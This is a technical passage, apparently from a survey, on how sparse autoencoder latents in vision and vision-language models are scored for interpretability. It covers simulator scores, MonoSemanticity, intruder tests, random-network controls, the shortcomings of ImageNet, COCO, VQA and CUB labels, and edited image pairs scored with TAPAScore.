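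Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the score to images by translating patches into words:

1. Train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image encoder.
2. Divide each image into a grid of four by four squares, and have LLaVA describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Take the ten images with the highest mean activation for a latent. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and prompt it for the common concept.
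4. Give the simulator this label and the captions for the other five top images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in all 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

For one latent, the label described green vegetation and the score was 0.76. The simulator often predicted 8 or 9 where the true value was 5, but correlation ignores differences in scale. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares. The average score for 100 latents fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the simulator's success depends on what the captions describe.

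Half of the test images are top-activating and half are random. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that this design fails its test for overly broad labels. Captions also leave out visual detail, so a low score may reflect a problem with the captions or the language model rather than the latent.

Random images are also easy to rule out. The look-alike pairs that Gu and colleagues used are a harder test, and labels written from top images did little better than guessing on birds and cars. These pairs test whether a label captures the detail that matters, but they are too unusual to show how well it predicts activations across a whole dataset. A thorough test would include both random images and look-alike pairs.

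Chiaburu and colleagues compared the automated score with human judgement in a small study, with 16 participants left after they removed unusable responses. For each of two latents, one for branches and one for water, each participant studied five images, guessed the concept, and then marked the activation in each square of ten new images as low, medium or high. Gemma, the language model used for both steps of the automated score, did the same task from captions. It scored 0.66 and 0.88, while the human participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

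Images that were harder for people also tended to be harder for Gemma, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the real agreement could be weak or strong. Both latents had a clear meaning, so the study can't show whether the score separates good latents from bad ones.

They then calculated the score for 27 combinations of SAE type, image encoder and dataset, and compared it with common measures of SAE quality. The score did not correlate strongly with any of them, and most of the other measures did not correlate strongly with one another. For example, the reconstructions from all nine TopK SAEs explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in the encoder's vectors, but the SAEs' average automated scores were only 0.02 to 0.16.

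This is good evidence against using reconstruction quality as a substitute for interpretability. It is weaker evidence about TopK SAEs in general, because 20 per cent of the latents in these SAEs (about 2,500) were active at every patch, compared with 0.2 per cent in the SAE of Zhang and colleagues. The comparison also averaged over many latents, so two measures could still agree on which latents within one SAE are the clearest.

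### How similar the activating images are

One of the measures in that comparison was the MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced to measure whether a unit responds to one kind of thing. It needs no label. An image encoder other than the one under study turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With $\tilde a_n$ as the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

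$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

This is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. Suppose four images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The last has no effect. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the third has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 to them, the score is

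$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.08 \times 0.2}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08} \approx 0.76.$$

A unit that responded to close-ups of koalas scored 0.9. To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people images for two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. There were 1,000 questions and 71 participants, and the majority of three answers decided each question. People agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 100 per cent when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56.6 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in score mean little.

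The score also depends on which inputs the second encoder represents as similar, so a latent for "three" or for diagonal lines could have a clear meaning and still get a low score.

Comparisons between SAE latents and ordinary neurons have another problem. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on one per cent of images, all nearly identical, and 0 on the rest. Its score is 1. If a neuron has the same top images but a rescaled activation of 0.5 on almost all the others, which have nothing in common, its score is about 0.0004, because the unrelated images have nearly all the weight. Part of the large advantage that Pach and colleagues found for SAE latents may therefore come from the latents being zero on most images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also reports that average scores of this kind don't clearly separate trained SAEs from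 untrained ones.

Chiaburu and colleagues used a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The latent with nearly identical images would score only about 0.0001, because only one pair in 10,000 consists of two images that activate it. Their formula therefore penalises sparse latents heavily. The sparsest type of SAE in their comparison had the lowest scores on this measure but the highest automated scores on average. Across the 27 combinations, their results give a correlation of about −0.33 between the two measures. Because the formula differs, this doesn't show that the original MonoSemanticity score is unrelated to the automated one.

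### Scoring a latent without an explanation

A score based on a label can be low because the latent is unclear or because the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by dropping the label. They count a latent as interpretable if a judge who has seen some activating examples can tell other activating examples from non-activating ones. Borowski and colleagues had already used a similar test for images.

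In their main test, the judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the test covers all ten tenths. This prevents the strongest examples from deciding the result, as they did for "red sports car".

For 105 latents from the small language model SmolLM2, human accuracy averaged 64 per cent, and 78 per cent for the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy tended to be lower, but its scores ranked the latents similarly (a correlation of 0.83). The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so people with less experience of SAEs might do worse.

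A faster version uses a small model to turn texts into vectors, then measures whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores when Paulo and Belrose trained the model for the task, and 0.42 without that training.

They also used the test to check whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five texts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation range than the other four. When the four came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 per cent of the time. In the reverse case, it found the intruder only about 13 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Strong examples seem to share something that weak ones often lack, and weak examples may be too varied for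 a strong one to stand out. A label based on the top examples may then be wrong for the weaker ones.

The intruders are chosen at random from inputs that activate other latents, so they are often easy to spot. A latent can also pass the test while failing to activate on many suitable inputs, as Tian and colleagues showed with sensitivity tests. Searching for a feature by name still requires a label.

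### How much depends on the sample

Scores for individual latents vary a great deal with which examples are chosen. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in automated scores came from each choice in the procedure. For the simulator's score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Rewording the labels affected this score much less than changing the draw did.

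Averages over many latents are far more stable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed an automated score five times on the same SAE and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. But the score didn't reliably distinguish four variants of one SAE design that Chanin trained.

Averaging over several draws also helps with a single latent, if the score is at least partly consistent. Van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of 18 per cent when a language model picked out activating passages. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how averaging improves reliability, gives about 14 draws to reach the 75 per cent they consider good. The simulator's score had an estimated reliability of about zero, so the formula gives no useful number of draws for it. Each draw in their experiment also produced a new label, so such an average would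 measure how easy the latent is to describe, not how good one particular label is.

### High scores from a random network

A reliable, high score still doesn't show that a network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. Some copies were entirely random, while others kept the trained token embeddings.

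A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in new texts activated that latent. Scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. For the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance.

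Labels may score well in the random-network control because the network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and some of this information survives through the layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on the word "cat". A high score for the label "the word cat" would be justified, because the label correctly predicts the activation, but the network has only passed on a property of its input.

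The latents did differ in the variety of tokens that activated them. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. To judge what training has added, it therefore helps to compare a score with the score for a random network and to check how many different tokens activate each latent.

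Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and froze the encoder directions in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The restricted SAEs had an automated score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

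The restrictions still leave room for learning. With fixed decoder directions, the encoder can learn which inputs should activate each latent. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a component of 0.6 in a direction perpendicular to it. That is a large change in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models tested, because two random directions in its 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The similar scores therefore show that the automated score doesn't distinguish these SAEs well, but they don't show that the restricted SAEs learned nothing.

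## Why benchmarks built for other tasks fall short, and what replaces them

Comparing a feature with a description requires labeled images. Few people have labeled images for interpreting features, so researchers borrow benchmarks built to train and test models. The labels in those benchmarks cover only what the original tasks required, so a feature that responds to anything else will seem to have no meaning or will get the nearest available label.

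### Object labels in ImageNet and COCO

The usual version of ImageNet is a test of image classification, so each photograph has one label from a list of 1,000 classes. The list includes 118 kinds of dog but no class for grass, fog or the colour red.

One way to use the labels is to measure how mixed a latent's top images are. If a share $p_c$ of them belongs to class $c$, their label entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

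The label entropy of a latent's 16 top images is 0 if they all have the same label and 4 if they all have different ones. In an early SAE trained on CLIP's class token with ImageNet photographs, latents for dogs had much higher label entropy than latents for other classes, because their top images mixed many breeds. The SAE may have failed to separate the breeds, but these latents may also represent dogs in general, or a type of coat that several breeds share. Most of the other latents in this SAE were active on seemingly random images and also had high label entropy. A latent for dogs can therefore get the same score as a latent that is active on unrelated images, because label entropy treats any two different labels as equally different, even if both are terrier breeds.

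The choice of classes also affects what the top images show. One latent in the same SAE seemed to represent Italy, and its top images included a surprising number of ambulances. ImageNet has a class for ambulances but none for Italian street scenes.

A single label also leaves out everything around the main object. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) estimates that about 75 per cent of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15 per cent are under water. A latent for beaches could have turtles in all its top images and so be mistaken for a latent for leatherback turtles. Images of turtles under water would expose the mistake, but the labels don't identify them.

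Choi and Lim use an SAE to find such contexts automatically. For each class and latent, they hide the region where the latent is active and measure how much worse CLIP matches the image with the class name. They repeat the measurement with only that region visible. If hiding the region makes little difference and the region alone matches poorly, the latent represents context. The method needs no extra annotation, but it can find only contexts that have a latent in the SAE, and they trained the SAE on ImageNet itself.

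COCO, a dataset for detecting and outlining objects, covers busier scenes and labels every object that belongs to one of 80 categories, but it has no labels for colours, materials or activities. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues looked for the latent that best matched COCO's category "sports ball". The four images that activated it most all related to tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball, and one had neither a visible ball nor the label. The latent probably represents tennis, but COCO has a category only for tennis rackets, not for tennis itself.

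### Questions about images

In visual question answering, people can ask about anything in a picture. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images to test whether a system could answer them. The answers are short, so they are easy to mark automatically.

Many of the questions were easy to answer without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions starting with "What sport is". For questions starting with "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was 87 per cent accurate. The question writers were looking at the image, so they rarely asked about things that weren't in it.

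To fix this, Goyal and colleagues built a second version, VQAv2. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar images for one with a different answer. They found none for 22 per cent of questions, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. A model that received only the question scored 48 per cent on the old version and 43 per cent on the new one. Always answering "yes" would have scored 24 per cent on the new version, so the wording still helped.

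VQAv2 pairs questions with COCO photographs, but a chatbot's vision encoder receives only the photographs, so the questions have no effect on its features. In the language model, the question alone can activate a feature.

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that represent spatial relations in a version of LLaVA. They selected VQAv2 questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" and looked for latents that were active more often on these than on VQAv2 questions in general. A latent for the word "left" would also pass this test, so they replaced the question with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and kept only the latents that stayed active. This removes latents that depend on a particular word. But the new prompt is still about positions, so a latent for the topic of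 position could remain active whatever the image shows.

They also removed each latent's direction from the vectors at the text positions. For the six latents with the largest effects, accuracy on questions about the matching relation fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, while accuracy on general yes/no questions fell by less than one. The model evidently uses these latents to answer spatial questions. But removing a latent for the word "above" would also lower accuracy on questions about what is above what and have little effect on most others. Keeping the question fixed and swapping the positions of the objects in the image would better show whether a latent represents the word or the spatial relation.

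More recent question sets vary in how much the image matters. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven models without any image. On A-OKVQA, which offers four choices, the models scored between 38 and 51 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, most scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. However, when Lan and colleagues replaced the object the question asked about with a different one, the six models they tested still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases, apparently because of the rest of the scene. A researcher who takes a correct "yes" as proof that the model has detected a baseball glove may therefore be looking for a glove feature in activations that only reflect a baseball field.

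*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model tried each image question in one training collection ten times without the image, it answered 33 per cent of them correctly at least once. This figure includes lucky guesses, and the model answered only 1 per cent correctly all ten times. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared ten benchmarks and found that adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 percentage point, on a set of medical questions, and 77 points, on questions about documents. A new benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) is fairly good at avoiding questions that can be answered without the image, since removing the image lowers accuracy on its basic questions by 34 to 61 points.

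Even when a question requires the image, its answer records only one fact about that image. For example, the answer to "What colour is the umbrella?" doesn't provide a label for a latent that responds to wet pavement.

### Bird attributes

CUB is far more detailed, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with 312 yes/no labels for attributes such as a spotted belly or black legs. Researchers mainly use it to train models to tell similar species apart. Because every photograph shows a bird, it can't be used to test whether a latent for striped breasts also responds to zebras or deckchairs.

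The labels are also unreliable. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found that when the majority of labels for a species say it has an attribute, only 57.5 per cent of the individual photographs are labelled with it. Some photographs may rightly lack the label, since a bird can have its back to the camera, but a latent that correctly detects the attribute would still appear to make many mistakes.

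Many studies replace the individual labels with the majority label for the species. This removes some noise but makes it harder to separate attributes from species. If every blue jay has the label "blue crown", a latent for blue jays will match that label well even if it ignores the crown.

Bader and colleagues showed that this confusion happens in practice. They tested concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of attributes and then use it to predict the species. For the test, they made SUB, 38,400 generated images of birds with one unusual attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to ignore such unusual prompts, so the researchers generated two images at once, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown, and averaged the generator's predictions wherever the two were similar. They reduced the averaging as the images took shape and discarded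 the second image at the end.

The table shows how often the models and people were right, in per cent. All the models had learned from the majority labels.

| | Attributes on CUB | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, trained in separate parts | 95.9 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| Concept bottleneck, trained as a whole | 96.1 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9 | 45.7 | 87.2 |
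| People | 79.4 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

The first two models beat people by a wide margin on CUB because the majority labels describe the typical member of a species, and the models had learned to predict those typical attributes. On SUB, they missed most of the new attributes and predicted the old one about half the time. Agreement with CUB's labels is therefore weak evidence that a model or latent detects the attribute itself.

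SUB is less suitable for testing individual latents because it has no picture of the same bird before the change. A generated blue jay with a yellow crown differs from any photograph of a blue jay in pose, background and style, so a change in activation could have several causes. Averaging over SUB's 50 images of each combination and comparing generated blue jays with different crowns would reduce the effect of random differences, but it would not remove the effect of other traits that the generator tends to draw along with a yellow crown.

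### The search for minimal pairs

A clean test needs minimal pairs, which are rare among real photographs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even a handwritten 2 and 3 usually also differ in slant and thickness. It approximates minimal pairs by matching each 2 with a 3 to minimize the total distance between the model's vectors for the paired images. The pairs in VQAv2 are also only approximately minimal.

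The look-alike pairs that Gu and colleagues used are also real photographs and require neither labels nor edits. They can test a proposed explanation but don't identify what changed. Gu and colleagues excluded latents with more than 20 per cent of their activation in the background, so their results don't cover latents that respond to context.

Computer-drawn images can be made in pairs that differ in exactly one detail. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places six kinds of shape in six colours on a three-by-three grid, so two images can differ only in the position of a star, for example. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses Sparse Numbers, a set of images that each contain about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Because the full contents of each image are known, researchers can check directly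 whether an SAE has found a latent for each number. But these images contain no fur, faces or weather, and a latent that works well on them may behave differently on photographs.

### Editing one thing in a photograph

Klotz and colleagues tried to combine exact pairs with realistic images. They made two sets of pairs, synCUB and synCOCO, by editing photographs with the image generator FLUX.2.

For synCUB, FLUX.2 edited a photograph of a bird to add an attribute, such as a spotted breast, using a second photograph of a bird with that attribute as a reference. It was prompted to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. Each edit therefore replaces one attribute with another, such as a plain breast with a spotted one.

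Each edited image in synCOCO is a photograph with every instance of one kind of object removed. Objects were never added, because adding them often gave absurd scenes, such as a car in place of a dining table. The kind removed was the one with the fewest instances in the photograph. If two kinds were equally rare, the larger one was removed to make sure the change was visible.

An image classifier then checked whether the right label had changed, and people reviewed pairs it flagged. For synCOCO, they also reviewed every pair that passed and rejected 36 per cent of these, mostly because part of the object was still there.

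| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |
| Rejected in a blind check, flagged pairs | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| Rejected in a blind check, unflagged pairs | 10.7% | 32.7% |

In the blind check, reviewers judged 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each dataset without knowing which were which. Nobody had reviewed synCUB's unflagged pairs before, so about a tenth of them are probably faulty. The flagged pairs may not be much better, since the original review removed 130 of roughly 1,650, or 8 per cent, while the blind reviewers rejected 21 per cent. If a tenth of the edits failed to change the attribute, even a perfect latent would respond in only 90 per cent of pairs.

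### Matching latents to attributes

Klotz and colleagues have to decide which latents represent the attribute before testing how those latents respond to an edit. They choose these latents using the original photographs. They treat each latent as either active or inactive on an image and use the F1 score to measure how well this matches the human labels.

One latent may not be enough, since an SAE can divide a concept among several. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds a small group for each attribute:

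1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Cross off the images on which this latent is active.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the images that are left.
4. Stop when adding a latent no longer improves the F1 score of the group, or when the group has three latents.

The group counts as active if any of its latents is. In steps 1 and 3, the method uses a variant of F1 called $F_{0.5}$, which penalises false alarms more than misses. For $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses, it is

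$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + 0.25\,FN + FP}.$$

Suppose that images 1 to 5 out of eight show a striped belly.

| Latent | Active on images | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| C | 4 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Choosing by F1 would select latent A, which covers all five images but also has two false alarms that no later choice can undo. Choosing by $F_{0.5}$ selects latent B first. Latent C then exactly matches the remaining images, 4 and 5, so B and C together have a perfect F1 score. On real data, groups chosen this way matched the labels better than single latents did for all four types of SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested.

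A larger SAE has more latents to choose from, and some will match an attribute by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets from the same procedure.

### Measuring the response to an edit

A group of latents can match an attribute on photographs because it responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute. The edited pairs test for this. For each pair $p$, let $c_p$ be 1 if the group is active on the original image and 0 if it isn't, and let $\hat c_p$ be the same for the edited image. The average change over $P$ pairs is

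$$\Delta = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\,(\hat c_p - c_p).$$

Klotz and colleagues calculate this once for the groups matched to the added attributes and once for those matched to the removed ones. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the difference:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose there are 100 pairs. The latents for the added attribute switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = (60 - 5)/100 = 0.55$. The latents for the removed attribute switch off in 50 and on in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = (5 - 50)/100 = -0.45$. The TAPAScore is $0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00$.

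The maximum score on synCUB is 2, so this result is half the maximum. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable. The score also ignores changes in strength, so a latent whose activation falls from 9 to 0.1 counts as unchanged. Klotz and colleagues chose this to avoid rewarding latents that represent different concepts at different strengths.

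A latent that switches on or off at every edit could still respond correctly to the intended one, so they also measured how often groups changed when the edit concerned a different attribute. This happened in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but 21 per cent is substantial for an edit meant to change nothing else. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a latent for yellow can belong to the groups for both yellow heads and yellow throats and would rightly respond to a change in either.

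### Trained, untrained and random latents

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations to test whether their scores measure anything that training produces. They ran the same comparisons for three older measures: the MonoSemanticity score, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) and CKNNA. FMS measures how well a small predictor can link latents to labelled attributes. CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the encoder's vector space stay close in the SAE's code.

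| Measure | Untrained SAE, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |
| MonoSemanticity score | Little difference | Little difference |
| FMS | Little difference on CUB | Little difference on CUB |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |

FMS did distinguish the trained SAEs on COCO, but only the matching score and TAPAScore passed the test on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older measures, because the MonoSemanticity score and FMS are meant for individual latents and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all latents. An untrained SAE may in fact preserve distances well, as CKNNA indicates, since random projections often do, but this makes CKNNA a poor measure of interpretability.

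The test of TAPAScore randomised the SAE but left the image encoder intact. It therefore doesn't show whether TAPAScore can distinguish an SAE trained on a trained encoder from one trained on an encoder with random weights. Automated scores failed to make that distinction in language models.

### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues then used the scores to compare SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents. The table shows the results for CLIP. (A Matryoshka SAE learns several dictionaries nested inside one another, and BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of images together.)

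| SAE type | Size with the best matching on CUB | TAPAScore on synCUB as size grows | TAPAScore on synCOCO as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Similar pattern to matching | Falls after about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Similar pattern to matching | Highest at 2,048 |
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls after about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

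The TopK result on birds shows why the edited pairs are necessary. As the dictionary grew, its latents agreed better with the labels on photographs but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Across all the SAEs, the two scores tended to rise together on synCUB, but on synCOCO they were almost unrelated for groups of latents and negatively related for single latents.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to larger studies. They trained on the class token, which gives one vector per image, so even all of CUB would provide fewer than three training vectors per latent in the largest SAE. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were also worse at reconstructing new CUB images, which is a sign of overfitting. With the image encoder DINOv2, larger dictionaries did less harm, and the Matryoshka SAE's TAPAScore on synCUB was highest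 at the largest sizes.

The comparison between SAE sizes also mixes the effect of having more latents with the effect of each latent being active less often, because the TopK limit leaves 32 latents active per image at every size. The average latent is active on 25 per cent of images in an SAE with 128 latents, but on only 0.8 per cent in one with 4,096. Three average latents from the larger SAE would cover at most 2.3 per cent of images, while the average attribute in CUB applies to about 10 per cent. Low coverage can't be the full explanation, though, because some latents are active much more often than average and allowing larger groups improved the matching only slightly.

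### What attribute lists and edits miss

A benchmark can match a latent only to an attribute that it labels. In the early CLIP SAE, some latents responded to pixelated images or to coloured fringes around objects, and neither CUB nor COCO has labels for these. Gu and colleagues report that the patch latent that contributed most to one of their class-token latents was an "elsewhere" latent, which indicates that an object is present by being active in the area around it. A list of bird parts would leave this latent unmatched, although the model uses it.

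Labels can also differ from the concepts an SAE learns. For "orange upperparts", Klotz and colleagues found that three of the four top images lacked the label because those birds were orange underneath. The latents seem to represent orange plumage in general, a clear concept that these labels count as an error. For "purple underparts", none of the four top images showed the attribute. So few birds in CUB have it that the SAE probably never learned a latent for it.

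*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, warns that edited images may contain traces of the editing, and therefore repeats its tests on unedited photographs. Every edit in synCOCO removes something, so if editing itself tends to switch latents off, for example by blurring the filled-in area, the TAPAScore will be too high. Removing a different object from the same photograph would provide a control. For example, the latents for an umbrella should switch off when the umbrella is removed, but not when a bench is removed instead.

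### What a better dataset needs

These problems suggest several requirements for a dataset meant for interpreting features:

- **A large and varied set of unlabelled images.** Labelled pairs are too few to train an SAE or to find unexpected triggers. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* has 710 controlled images, so it adds 50,000 unlabelled ones from three sources to train its SAEs.
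- **Labels for more than the main object.** They should cover the background, textures, activities and the quality of the photograph, and distinguish an attribute that is absent from one that is out of view. Since no list will be complete, latents without a match should count as unexplained, not as meaningless.
- **Unusual combinations.** Without blue jays that lack a blue crown, a latent for the species can pass for a latent for the attribute. The same attribute should also appear on other kinds of object.
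- **Pairs that differ in one respect, with controls.** The edits should add the attribute in some pairs and remove it in others. Some pairs should change something unrelated, and real photographs should confirm the result.
- **Separate variation of image and text.** For features inside a language model, the same question should come with different images and the same image with different questions.
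- **Human checks of the pairs that software accepts.** The instructions to the reviewers matter too. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, found that people answered 81 per cent of questions about images correctly when they read the question first and had unlimited time. After a glimpse of 80 milliseconds, with the question shown only afterwards, they answered 67 per cent correctly.
- **Enough pairs for each attribute.** synCOCO has about 32 per object. If latents switch off in half of the pairs and on in 5 per cent, the average change is −0.45, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than 500 pairs.
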